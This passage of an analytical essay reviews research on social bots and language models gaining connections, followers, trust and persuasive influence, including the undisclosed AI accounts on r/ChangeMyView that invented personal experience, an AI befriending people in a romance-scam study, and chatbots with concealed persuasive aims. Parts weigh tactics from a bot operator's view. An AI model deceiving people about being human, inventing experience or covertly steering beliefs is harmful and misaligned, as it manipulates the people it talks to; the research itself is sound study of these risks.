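### Mutual friends

The largest difference in the Facebook experiment was between random strangers, 19% of whom accepted a bot's request, and friends of friends, 59% of whom did. Boshmaf and colleagues attribute this to triadic closure, the tendency of two people who share a contact to connect. Reciprocity can't easily explain it, since a bot has done no more for a friend of a friend than for a stranger.

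But triadic closure may not explain all of it either, because the two groups differed. Someone with 500 friends is far more likely than someone with 20 to know a person who had accepted a bot, so the second stage probably reached people with unusually many friends. Boshmaf and colleagues found that such people accepted more often even when they shared no friends with the bot. People who accept strangers may also have friends with similar habits. And by the second stage the bots had more friends, which made them look more like real users.

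Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025), in *Tendencies toward triadic closure*, separated the effect of a mutual contact from these other influences. According to MIT Sloan's *The invisible handshake* (2025), bots on X followed ordinary users, and some followed back. Suppose Bob was a user who followed back. The researchers found people who followed Bob but had no other link to the bot, and had the bot follow them too. In one randomly chosen group, Bob still followed the bot, so people could see him as a mutual contact on the bot's profile. In the other group, the researchers broke the link between Bob and the bot before the bot followed anyone in the group.

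Seeing a mutual contact made people 35% more likely to follow the bot back. This is a relative increase, so if 10 in 100 people would have followed back anyway, 13 or 14 would do so after seeing a mutual contact. The effect was larger among people who had interacted more with that contact. Mosleh and colleagues conclude that people do tend to close triangles, but much less than earlier observational studies implied.

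If a mutual friend had the same effect on Facebook, it would have raised the acceptance rate from 19% to about 26%, well short of the actual 59%. The comparison is rough because accepting a friend request on Facebook is a bigger step than following someone on X, and many people in the second stage shared several friends with the bot. Even so, a good part of the increase probably came from differences in who received the requests.

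Mutual friends still matter a great deal to a bot's operator, because they help with the next request as well as the current one. Everyone who accepts a bot gives it the kind of credential Lin described, usually without meaning to, because their friends then see a stranger whom someone they know has apparently approved.

### Photographs

The higher acceptance rate for female profiles suggests that some people were responding to a photograph. Krombholz, Merkl and Weippl (2012), in *Fake Identities in Social Media*, found a larger difference with eight invented Facebook profiles in Austria. For a month they sent friend requests to people Facebook suggested. By June 2012, the profiles of two teenage girls and a 25-year-old woman had between 204 and 272 friends each, while that of a 39-year-old lawyer had 20. A profile with a picture of a cartoon cat had 99, more than those of a 40-year-old woman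 and a teenage boy.

These are numbers of friends, not acceptance rates, so they depend partly on how many requests each profile could send. Facebook temporarily blocked every profile from sending requests at least once because people had rejected earlier ones, and it blocked the lawyer most often. Rejections therefore reduced the lawyer's number of friends both directly and by limiting how many requests he could send.

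Attraction could explain some of the results. The 25-year-old woman had mostly male friends, and men sent her flirtatious messages throughout the experiment. It explains the teenage girls' results less well, because one had more female friends than male and the other had about equal numbers. Their friends clustered around the schools their profiles listed, and one person shared 138 friends with one of the girls. The girls seem to have done well because they looked like schoolmates.

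Elyashar's Facebook bots are better evidence that a pretty face is unnecessary. The female profiles showed women whose faces were not visible, and the male profiles showed things like puppies and expensive cars. In the first study, between 45% and 56% of the employees the bots approached still accepted. A photograph can probably raise the acceptance rate by several percentage points, as it seems to have done for Boshmaf and colleagues, but most of the people who accepted must have had some other reason.

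### Collectors

Some people accept almost anyone. In the table above, people with very large numbers of contacts accepted strangers about three times as often as random Facebook users did. They also sent friend requests to bots. One of Elyashar's bots received 96 unsolicited friend requests in 20 days, after sending only 58 of its own to people with more than 1,000 friends. By comparison, Boshmaf and colleagues' 102 bots received 331 in total over eight weeks.

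The link between having many friends and accepting requests exists partly because people who accept everyone end up with many friends. That does not matter much to a bot's operator, who only needs to know whom to ask. Knowing who is likely to accept can also help defenders. Boshmaf's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Security analysis of malicious socialbots on the web*, describes a system called Íntegro that predicts which users are likely to accept fake accounts and uses the predictions to find the fakes. In a trial at Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain, Íntegro allowed the company to detect at least ten times as many fake accounts as its existing system did.

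People who collect contacts might accept requests partly out of reciprocity, if they feel they ought to say yes to anyone who asks. But a collector with 3,000 friends is unlikely to feel much obligation to the latest one. Such people are the easiest for a bot to connect with, and probably among the least likely to do it a favour later.

### Indifference and mistaken recognition

Accepting a request takes so little effort that many people may not think about it. Krombholz and colleagues found that almost everyone who wrote to one of their profiles had accepted its request before asking things like "From where do I know you?" One person posted a similar question on the invented teenage boy's page. Several of his friends joined in, tried to work out how they all knew him, and decided that they must have gone to the same school.

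These people cared who he was, but they assumed that they knew him and had forgotten how, which is often a reasonable guess about a half-familiar name with many mutual friends. The cloned profiles relied on a stronger version of the same mistake. Krombholz and colleagues also noticed that as the profiles gained friends, people became less sceptical and fewer asked questions.

Acceptance rates vary too much with who is asking for pure indifference to explain them. People also check claims that are easy to verify. One of Elyashar's Xing bots claimed to work for the company whose employees it was approaching. Several employees looked it up in the company's personnel software, and some told it they knew it was not a colleague. Xing blocked it a few days later, after 22 of 85 employees had accepted. A bot that posed as a recruiter at another firm did much better, with 123 acceptances from 241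 requests, perhaps because a recruiter is useful to know. However, the two bots approached different companies, so the difference may have had other causes.

People also prefer accounts that resemble them. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, using bots that declared a preference for one of the two main American parties. A later experiment, *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, found that users were about 5 percentage points less likely to follow back a bot that favoured the other party. Both kinds of bot had followed the user first, so reciprocity alone can't explain the difference.

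### What is left for reciprocity

Reciprocity may still account for some of the connections. In the experiment on X, some people followed the bot back even when they could see no mutual contact. They may have been returning a courtesy, but they may also have been curious or wanted more followers. To separate these explanations, researchers could show the same profile to two random groups, have the bot follow only the people in one group, and count how many in each followed it. The difference would measure the effect of being followed first, though it would still include people hoping to keep a follower.

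Evidence from Facebook and Xing suggests that whether people accept a bot's request depends mainly on mutual friends, apparent familiarity and the habits of people with many contacts. Bots can therefore make connections on a large scale without exploiting reciprocity much, and making people feel less obliged to bots would probably do little to stop them accepting requests. A bot with 1,000 new friends may also find that none of them feel they owe it anything, because it has not done anything for them.

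Once the connection exists, an agent could try to add the small favours that the friend request left out. Some people started a conversation with Krombholz and colleagues' profiles by asking how they knew each other. A language model could invent a plausible answer and then start doing favours.

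## Attention and followers gained by simple bots

A bot can also attract attention without asking anyone for a connection. An account's popularity consists of the attention it gets, such as visits, messages and likes, and the one-way ties others make to it, such as follows. Popularity doesn't imply trust or influence. People may follow a disgraced politician out of fascination, without believing him or changing what they do. Aiello and colleagues cite research which found that Twitter users can be popular without being influential, and vice versa.

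### The visitor on aNobii

The aNobii bot became popular by accident. Aiello and colleagues had been collecting data from the site since September 2009 to study how members form ties. Some pages were open only to members, so the researchers made an empty account, named "lajello" after an email address. aNobii later changed its default settings so that members could see their last 30 logged-in visitors in a private guestbook. From then on, each crawl left the bot's name in tens of thousands of guestbooks.

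Besides the 2,435 public messages, the bot received more than 200 private ones. By December 2011, only one member, a well-known writer, had received public messages from more people. The bot's page got over 66,000 visits. Members made 211 ties to the bot, which put it among the top 0.3% of members.

These numbers are small compared with the number of people the bot contacted. The site's social network grew from about 87,000 to 180,000 members during the experiment, so the 1,263 people who wrote to the bot publicly were roughly 1% of the membership. The bot's page got about 27 visits for every public message and 313 for every tie. Some people must have visited repeatedly, but most visits evidently led to neither.

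The attention also depended on the bot staying active. Each round of visits set off a burst of messages, which soon died down. In mid-February 2011, after 15 rounds, the researchers stopped the bot until September. Hardly anyone wrote to it in those seven months, and when the visits resumed, messages came in at their old pace again.

This fits poorly with Coleman's picture of favours as credit slips that someone can hold and use later. Hundreds of people had written to the bot by February, but its past visits brought it almost nothing once it stopped making new ones. A person who dropped out of a circle of friends for seven months would expect somebody to ask where they had gone. But the decay is less of a problem for software than for people, because a program can keep visiting pages indefinitely at little cost.

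### What "52%" means

In November 2011 Aiello and colleagues tested whether the bot could influence people. They had it write to Italian members, who made up about 60% of the site, and suggest that each add a particular person as a contact. Half of the members in the sample had written to the bot before. For some members, a program chose a likely contact from their contacts' contacts, using signs such as shared books and groups. Others got a random name. In a quarter of the pairs, the bot also suggested the member to the other person. It sent about 3,000 suggestions in one night.

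Over the next 36 hours, 361 recipients made at least one new tie, and 52% of them (about 188 people) made the tie the bot had suggested. The researchers call this a 52% success ratio, but it excludes recipients who made no new ties. Across all the suggestions, the success rate was about 6%.

Of the recipients who added a contact, 52% added the one the bot had named. That figure would have been 100% if only three recipients had added a contact and all three had followed the suggestion, even if the other 2,997 had ignored it. The 6% is a better measure of how often a suggestion worked. It may be slightly low, because administrators soon suspended the account and deleted its messages, so some recipients may never have seen theirs.

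Neither figure shows how many people would have made the same tie anyway. This is a problem for the suggestions the program chose, because it picked pairs who were likely to connect. The random suggestions are better evidence. Only about 21 of the roughly 1,200 people who got a random name added it (under 2%), and they made up 11% of the successes. Hardly anyone would add one particular stranger within 36 hours by coincidence, so the bot probably influenced most of those 21.

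Well-chosen suggestions worked far better on members who had already written to the bot. Aiello and colleagues conclude that the bot was more persuasive to people who were aware of it. But those members had chosen to write to a stranger with an empty profile, so they were probably more sociable than the rest and more likely to be online that day. They might have accepted more suggestions from any account. To test whether the earlier contact made the difference, the researchers would have needed to choose at random whom the bot visited.

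Suggestions succeeded most often when both people in a pair received one. Many of these pairs talked before agreeing to connect, so the other person did some of the persuading. Following a suggestion also took almost no effort, since it only meant adding a contact on aNobii.

### Admirers and enemies

About 59% of the public messages were positive and 16% were negative. At first people welcomed the bot. Later they began to ask who it was and why its page stayed empty, and a small but growing number became hostile. Several wrote that they felt watched or that the visits violated their privacy, although the bot read only what any member could read.

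The suggestions brought the disagreement into the open. Members posted more than 400 messages on the bot's page in 36 hours, and the busiest day had about ten times as many messages as any earlier peak. Supporters formed a group called "Hands off lajello", which had 102 members, and 72 people joined a group against the bot's unrequested suggestions. The two groups were already somewhat separate socially, as 74% of the social ties among their members joined people on the same side, compared with 52% when Aiello and colleagues rewired the ties at random.

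Imitators made empty profiles and silently visited people, and they received messages too. This suggests that the method worked for more than one account, though members were already talking about lajello by then.

The timing would discourage an operator, because the bot had visited people for months without losing its account, then lost it soon after first asking them to do something.

### Followers and conversation on Twitter

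Gaining ties was simpler on Twitter, where a bot could follow people and wait for them to follow back. In January and February 2011, the Web Ecology Project, a research group, held a two-week contest in which three teams released bots among 500 Twitter users who were interested in cats and did not know about the contest. *When social bots attack* (Wagner, Mitter and colleagues, 2012) describes the rules and results. Each team's lead bot earned one point for every target who followed it and three points each time a target replied to it, mentioned it or retweeted one of its posts.

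| Lead bot | Mutual follows | Replies, mentions and retweets | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| JamesMTitus | 107 | 198 | 701 |
| ninjzz | 99 | 28 | 183 |
| sarahbalham | 119 | 17 | 170 |

Sarahbalham, the bot with the most mutual follows, came last. It posted only 143 tweets and seldom addressed anyone. The winner, JamesMTitus, claimed to be a 24-year-old cat enthusiast from New Zealand, tweeted a lot and often replied to people. It also had five support bots, which made connections but never tweeted, while ninjzz had ten and sarahbalham had none. With only three teams that differed in so many ways, it is impossible to tell which part of the winner's approach mattered. But the results show that bots with similar numbers of followers can get very different amounts of conversation.

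Of the 500 targets, 202 responded to a bot in some way, and 87 of these first did so on the second day. Wagner and colleagues suspected that some used software to follow back automatically. When they studied what kind of person responds, they excluded the roughly two-thirds of responders who had responded before the seventh day. The remaining responders talked with many different people and used more affectionate language than the targets who ignored the bots.

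Popularity is even easier to confuse with influence when a company sells a score meant to measure influence. In *You followed my bot! Transforming robots into influential users in Twitter*, Messias, Schmidt and colleagues (2013) tested two such rating services, Klout and Twitalyzer, by running simple bots and checking their scores. They concluded that the services did not measure influence well, since simple strategies were enough to make a bot look influential.

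Klout gave each user a score from 1 to 100, using a secret formula that took account of followers, retweets and mentions. One of the bots that Messias and colleagues ran reached 37.5 and the other only 12.3. A later bot reached 42 within a month, close to the 44 of a senior researcher at Microsoft. These scores aren't evidence that the bots changed anyone's mind, but a high score could still be useful to an operator because people might take it as a credential.

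### Which bots gained the most followers

The bot that scored 42 was one of 120 that Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues (2014), in *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter*, ran for 30 days to find out which features attract followers. Their expanded account, *An empirical study of socialbot infiltration strategies in the Twitter social network* (2016), revises some of the numbers, and I use the later ones here. The bots varied in three features:

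- gender, shown by a name and photograph;
- activity, with gaps of up to one hour or up to two hours between bouts of following and posting;
- posting method, which was either to copy other people's tweets or to copy about half and generate the rest with a program that chose each word by looking at the two before it.

The researchers used a factorial design, testing every combination of three features instead of changing one at a time. Each feature had two versions, which gave eight combinations. They assigned five bots to each combination in each of three groups of target users, for a total of 120 bots. With this design, every bot helps to measure the effect of all three features.

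The analysis gives each feature a value x of −1 or +1 (for example, −1 for low activity and +1 for high) and describes the average number of followers as

y = Q₀ + Q₁x₁ + Q₂x₂ + Q₃x₃ + terms for combinations of features.

Q₀ is the overall average. Each of the other Qs is half the difference between the two versions of a feature, and its square determines how much of the variation between bots that feature explains.

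In a made-up example with two features, quiet bots average 20 followers if they only copy tweets and 30 if they also generate them, while busy bots average 60 and 90. The busy bots average 75 overall and the quiet ones 25, so Q for activity is half the difference, or 25. The same calculation gives a Q of 10 for posting method. Q for the combination is 5, because generating tweets gains more followers for busy bots than for quiet ones. The squares are 625, 100 and 25, so activity explains 625/750, or 83%, of the variation.

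Freitas and colleagues found that activity explained the most variation in all three groups of targets:

| Target users | Gender | Activity | Posting method | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | 4.2% | 61.9% | 16.9% | 17.0% |
| Software developers | 4.0% | 72.6% | 2.8% | 20.6% |
| Developers connected to one another | 20.5% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 28.2% |

Each row adds up to 100%, with no share assigned to chance. The researchers averaged the bots that had the same features before calculating the percentages, so chance differences between those bots ended up in the percentages shown. The analysis also left out the 38 of 120 bots that Twitter had suspended. The large effect of activity is believable, but I would not read much into a difference of a few percentage points.

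It is also unclear why activity helped, because the experiment varied following and posting together. More following could bring return follows, and more posting made the bots easier to notice.

Bots that generated some of their tweets gained slightly more followers and many more interactions than bots that only copied tweets, even though the generated text included lines such as "take me to fernandos and you'll see". Freitas and colleagues inferred that users could not tell human tweets from generated ones, but many followers may not have been reading closely.

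Bots did best with developers who had no particular connection to one another and worst with developers who formed a dense network. Coleman would have expected a close community to be harder to enter. But the connected developers also tended to have more followers already, so another one may have meant less to them.

### Likes, retweets and similar tastes

Hosseini Moghaddam, Khademi and Abbaspour (2019), in *Does Homophily Make Socialbots More Influential?*, tested whether bots do better when they resemble the people they follow. Homophily is the tendency to form ties with similar people. The study ran 256 Twitter bots in two batches of 128, each for 40 days. In the second batch, some bots chose people to follow from their existing contacts' followers. Some also retweeted or liked a post by each person they followed, or shared a popular tweet on the same subject.

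| What the bots did | Average followers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 80 |
| Showed similar interests | 80 |
| Followed people near their existing contacts | 136 |
| Both | 209 |

Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues treat the bot's likes and retweets as signs of shared taste, but these are also small favours. They seem to have helped quite a lot when the bot approached people near its contacts, but not at all when it approached random people. If favours alone created a sense of debt, they should have helped with random people too.

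However, the evidence for this is weak. Under the design the researchers describe, only four of the 128 bots would have used neither method, so the first average could easily have been different. Bots that retweeted and liked posts were also more active. When the researchers looked at liking separately, it made no significant difference to the typical number of followers.

### Courtesy, curiosity and other bots

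On aNobii, people's early greetings to the bot that visited them look like reciprocity. Curiosity explains the rest of the response at least as well, since the bot's profile was empty, it never answered, and people kept asking what it wanted. The timing of the messages can't distinguish courtesy from curiosity, because both would fade when the visits stopped. I suspect curiosity accounts for most of the 66,000 page visits and courtesy for a fair share of the first messages.

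The 120 Twitter bots run by Freitas and colleagues received 4,601 follows from 1,952 users, not counting follows from one another. The bots had only 600 targets and otherwise followed only accounts that had followed them first, so at least 1,352 of their followers (69%) were not returning a follow. The share of follows that were not returning one may be lower, because one target could follow many bots.

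Some of the 1,352 were probably bots themselves. The average number of followers fell in the first few days because unknown accounts that had followed the bots unfollowed them when they weren't followed back. Freitas and colleagues presumed that these accounts were automated. Such accounts follow the bots in order to be followed back, just as the bots follow people, and neither gains a follower who will read its posts.

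Automatic follow-backs by real people are harder to classify. Someone who sets up software to return every follow has chosen to reciprocate in general, but may never notice each account it follows. The bot's operator gains very little beyond a higher follower count.

### Follow-backs in 2025 and 2026

The old numbers are a poor guide to what a bot would gain today, because Klout closed in 2018 and Twitter has become X. *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025) describes a study that used advertisements to encourage followers of misinformation accounts to follow health accounts. It reports that X's current data service no longer let the researchers collect follower information that would have been trivial to get from Twitter. One of the health accounts, Those Nerdy Girls, shared its list of followers, which showed that it had gained three. The advertisements did nobody a favour, so this was not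 a test of reciprocity, but it shows how little a request alone can achieve.

People still return follows, but selectively. Kellogg Insight's *Why That "Follow-Back" on Social Media Is Not Guaranteed* (2025) summarises research by Krishnan Nair, Mohsen Mosleh and Maryam Kouchaki, who found that people of all political views were less likely to follow back users from certain racial groups. A bot operator can avoid that disadvantage by choosing the bot's persona.

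Many accounts now trade follows openly. *#TeamFollowBack* (Elmas, Randl and Attia, 2024) is the first large-scale study of accounts that inflate their follower counts this way, and it describes 12 communities of them on X. The researchers collected the accounts with honeypots, decoys meant to attract them.

One motive for seeking attention is money, because X has paid some users a share of its advertising revenue since July 2023, and the payment rises with the number of views. *Impression Zombies* (Uehara and Murayama, 2026) studied accounts that post irrelevant replies under popular Japanese posts, apparently to earn this money. In data from 2024, 32% of these accounts followed about as many people as followed them, compared with 15% of other users. "Follow back" was also the phrase that most distinguished their profiles, but this finding is less reliable. The study identified these accounts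 partly by whether their profiles were in a language other than Japanese, which makes any common English phrase look distinctive.

Much of this reciprocity may occur among the manipulators themselves. *Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026) compares 70 known troll accounts in Korea with 81 other accounts and finds mutual following 138 times more common among the trolls. None of the other accounts followed a troll or was followed by one. The sample is small, and the trolls had 4,309 followers in total, some of whom may have been ordinary people. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat extensive mutual following as evidence of public support.

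Newer platforms also offer ways to gain followers without following anyone. In 2024, Bluesky, a rival to X, introduced starter packs, which are lists of accounts that a newcomer can follow all at once. According to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026), they produced up to 43% of daily follows at their peak. *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025) found that the benefits went mostly to the accounts on the lists, and warned that people might sell places on them. A bot on Bluesky might therefore gain more by persuading the owner of one popular list to add it than by following thousands of strangers.

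Bots can also draw attention to other people's posts. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025) describes a study of CommentRobot, which uses a language model to comment on posts on the Chinese platform Weibo. Other users were more likely to engage with a post after the bot had commented on it, so its comments were more useful favours than most of the likes and follows in the earlier experiments. But the people who received the comments did not post more overall, much as Oda and colleagues found with their Reddit awards.

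## Trust and persuasion by language models

The bots on aNobii and Twitter could attract attention, but few could hold a conversation. Language models can, so researchers have begun to test whether an automated account can also win people's trust and change their minds.

Researchers often measure trust, the willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another, by asking people in a questionnaire how much they would rely on or confide in a partner. They can also have the partner make a request and count how many people comply.

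Neither method is perfect. Giving warm answers on a questionnaire commits a person to nothing, and they may still refuse to lend the partner $20. Compliance is a real act, but people also comply out of politeness or because they want what the partner is offering.

People can also trust a language model that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models discuss conspiracy theories with Americans who were unsure about them. Those whose model argued for the theory reported more trust in AI afterwards than those whose model argued against it.

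### A week of messages

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend people by text message over weeks or months and then steer them into fake investments. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, they used both a questionnaire and a request to test whether a language model could do the befriending.

The researchers recruited volunteers from a university community and its networks, and 22 completed the main study. Participants thought the research was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, and the researchers asked them to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent. Participants learned about the AI only at the end.

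Both partners worked from a plan based on scammers' own manuals. They were supposed to be supportive, take an interest in the participant's life and gradually talk about their own, while keeping the relationship platonic. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. Participants then rated both partners on established scales of trust and connection.

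The AI scored higher than the human on overall trust, an average of these scales (p = 0.007). The evidence was strongest for emotional trust (p = 0.004), followed by a feeling of connection (p = 0.020). The AI also scored higher for reliability, but not significantly (p = 0.076). An agent trying to obtain money would probably need both emotional trust and perceived reliability, since people can be fond of a friend and still not lend him money because he is unreliable.

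When the partners recommended their apps, 46% of participants (about ten people) installed the AI's and 18% (about four) installed the human's. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people installed both apps, because only those who installed just one help to compare the partners. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time (McNemar's exact test). If nobody installed both, it would occur by chance 18% of the time.

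The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle app, each with a different pretext, so some people may have preferred the productivity app itself. Installing either app was a small favour, and participants knew they were in a university study, which may have made the suggestion look safer than it would from a stranger online. Gressel and colleagues accept that the 46% does not predict how many people would hand over money.

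The human partners may also have been easy to beat. Real scammers have months of practice, and many are trafficking victims who work under threat of violence. Gressel and colleagues therefore think their staff probably did worse than a criminal syndicate would. The study shows that an AI can win more trust than some briefly trained university employees, but not that it can outdo professional scammers.

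The study also made it easier for the AI to get replies by asking participants to talk every day. Outside a study, most people can ignore a message from a stranger, and many do. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled in the main study withdrew for lack of time or interest, so those who remained may have been unusually willing to chat. A week is also too short to show whether the AI could have kept a friendship going for months.

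Some participants briefly suspected the AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. It sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, but people accepted its apology for being forgetful. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. One participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

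Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, in which people reinterpret oddities they had earlier excused. But the second task was also much easier. Participants knew that exactly one of their two partners was an AI and had to pick which, so random guessing would have given about 11 correct answers. Telling someone with 300 online contacts that a few of them may be bots helps much less.

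### Arguments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users, to test whether an AI could change people's opinions. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta".

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) summarises the experiment. The university's ethics committee approved it, and it caused an outcry when the community found out. Accounts that did not disclose their use of AI replied to 1,061 posts. For each post, software drafted 16 replies, a language model chose the best one, and a researcher checked it. The team randomly assigned the posts to three conditions.

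| Who wrote the comment | What the model had to work with | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | The post | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| AI, personalised | The post, plus guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 0.18 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| AI, community-aligned | The post, plus training on earlier comments that had won deltas | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
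| Human users | | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

The confidence intervals, which show roughly which true rates are compatible with the data, overlap almost completely for the generic and personalised comments, so tailoring comments to guesses about the poster made little or no difference. That is mildly reassuring, because an agent that befriends people would learn a lot about them. But the experiment used only five demographic facts and did not test the much fuller knowledge that a friend has.

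The accounts also gained more than 10,000 "karma" points, Reddit's measure of reputation, or about nine for each post they answered. Like a high Klout score, their karma could serve as a credential.

All three AI conditions did much better than the human users, but the comparison has several weaknesses. One is that the researchers kept only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the rest had been deleted. People who dislike the replies they get may be more likely to delete a post and less likely to award a delta. If so, leaving these posts out would make the AI look more persuasive than it was.

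As a rough estimate, if the three conditions were equally common among the 478 posts and none of the deleted posts led to a delta, the AI accounts would have won about 70 deltas from 1,061 posts, or 6.6% instead of 14.6%. Even in this worst case, they would have done more than twice as well as the human users.

The human baseline is a more serious problem, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to humans or AI. The human rate covers everyone who chose to reply directly to a post, however carelessly, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The AI accounts also skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events, and those posts may have been harder to argue about.

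The researchers tried to deal with this by comparing the AI with individuals who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised comments had a higher success rate than about 99% of these users and 98% of the experts among them, who had each won at least 30 deltas before that year began. This is better evidence, although those users chose which posts to answer and the AI accounts did not have the same choice.

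A researcher checked the comments to keep out harmful or unethical ones, so the experiment did not test an agent acting alone. An unsupervised agent might have posted something that got its account banned, or it might have been more persuasive with fewer limits.

A delta is also an ambiguous measure of influence. It records what a poster was willing to acknowledge publicly, soon after reading an argument they had asked for. Some posters may have awarded one partly out of courtesy to someone who had put effort into a reply. Deltas also do not show whether anyone still held the new opinion a month later.

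### Invented experience

Moderators later released the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them. It counted how often the accounts used social identity and claims of authority, such as a profession, a personal experience or an outside source.

Of the comments, 42.9% claimed an identity for the account, and 67.2% either did that or mentioned other people's identities. Appeals to outside sources, such as laws or research, appeared in 74.8% of comments, and appeals to personal experience appeared in 64.7%. Only 3.9% claimed formal credentials.

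Readers cannot easily check a stranger's life story, as they can a law. One of Elyashar's Xing bots ran into trouble because employees could search for it in their company's personnel software. An account that claims years of work in technology without naming an employer avoids that risk. The accounts may have relied on claims of personal experience for this reason, or the models may have copied how people write on Reddit.

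In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Many of the Reddit comments did both. A poster could evaluate the argument for higher teachers' pay, but not the invented teacher's experience.

Jaidka and Ahmed think that the accounts claimed authority more often than people usually do on r/ChangeMyView. They base this on earlier studies of human comments rather than on human replies in the same discussions. A language model labelled the comments, though people checked samples of its work. The released comments do not show which of the three conditions they came from, and the analysis did not compare comments that won deltas with those that failed. The analysis therefore shows that invented experience was common, but does not show that it made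 the comments more persuasive.

### Debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that randomly assigned 6,923 people to chat with an AI or a human, without telling them which. The Reddit experiment lacked this random comparison. Everyone in the four experiments had agreed to take part in a study.

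Three of the experiments were about British policy. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Compared with this group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the persuasive AI gave 21.3 pence more.

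This is good evidence that an AI can persuade people to donate money, but the donors did not need to trust their chat partner much. The money went to a famous charity through a research project, so the partner could not keep it. People would need to trust an account more if it asked for £1 for itself or for a sick relative. Canvassers may also do better in person than by typing, since they can use their voice and face.

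Other research suggests that AI can influence what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues, who draw on that work, note that an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. An operator therefore can't assume that the people whose opinions shift most will do the most for it.

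The AI seems to have won the policy arguments mainly by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54 and took about a minute and a half to arrive. The researchers brought 43 debaters back, let them practise against the AI and showed them what it would have written in their place, but this did not make them significantly more persuasive. When the researchers limited the AI to writing at human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

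Across groups of humans and versions of the AI, persuasion was closely correlated with the number of factual claims in a conversation. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were poor at noticing when a partner had made things up. The number of claims may not have caused the persuasion, since conversations with more claims differed in other ways. Still, the results suggest that an AI can change people's opinions without first befriending them.

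About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and again asked them to donate, but could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. A contact who gives once and then forgets about it is much less useful to an agent trying to build social capital than one who would help again.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

An agent that knows someone for months could drop hints instead of arguing its case in one sitting. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with an AI that openly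 tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Here the chatbot concealed its aim, whereas the accounts on WhatsApp and Reddit concealed that they were AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats persuasion as two steps, in which people first receive a message and then accept it. Concealing the aim makes the first step harder, because it is hard to keep the conversation on the subject. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may hardly ever give it a reason to mention economic policy,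 while a chatbot that is open about its aim can discuss the policy for the whole conversation.

Hidden aims may work better when people ask an AI for advice on the thing it is trying to influence. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues on financial and emotional decisions, in which people who dealt with an AI with a concealed aim shifted towards harmful choices. The concealed aim alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological tactics.

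Shen and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,035 people asked an AI for practical advice. In some conditions, the AI had a hidden incentive, such as getting people to spend money or rely on it more. They found that existing methods of spotting manipulative language did not predict how much people's beliefs changed, so a conversation that looks harmless can still have a large effect.

The gap between 1 and 21 points may also shrink over time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their policy conversations with the AI and found that its effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point shift faded at the same rate, about 3 points would remain. Hidden argument could continue throughout those months, although nobody knows whether its effect would grow.

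An operator might still prefer hidden influence because many people avoid open persuasion. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found that people in the United States and Britain saw openly persuasive outreach as less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom. People in Britain were also less willing to take part in it.

Suppose an operator has a million users and hidden argument does shift opinion by 1 point. It would change the answers of about 10,000 people. To change as many answers openly, at 21 points per conversation, the operator would need about 48,000 users, or roughly one in 21, to agree to talk. If fewer agreed, hidden argument would change more answers in total. But with only about a thousand people in each group, an effect as small as 0.034 standard deviations is hard to distinguish from zero.
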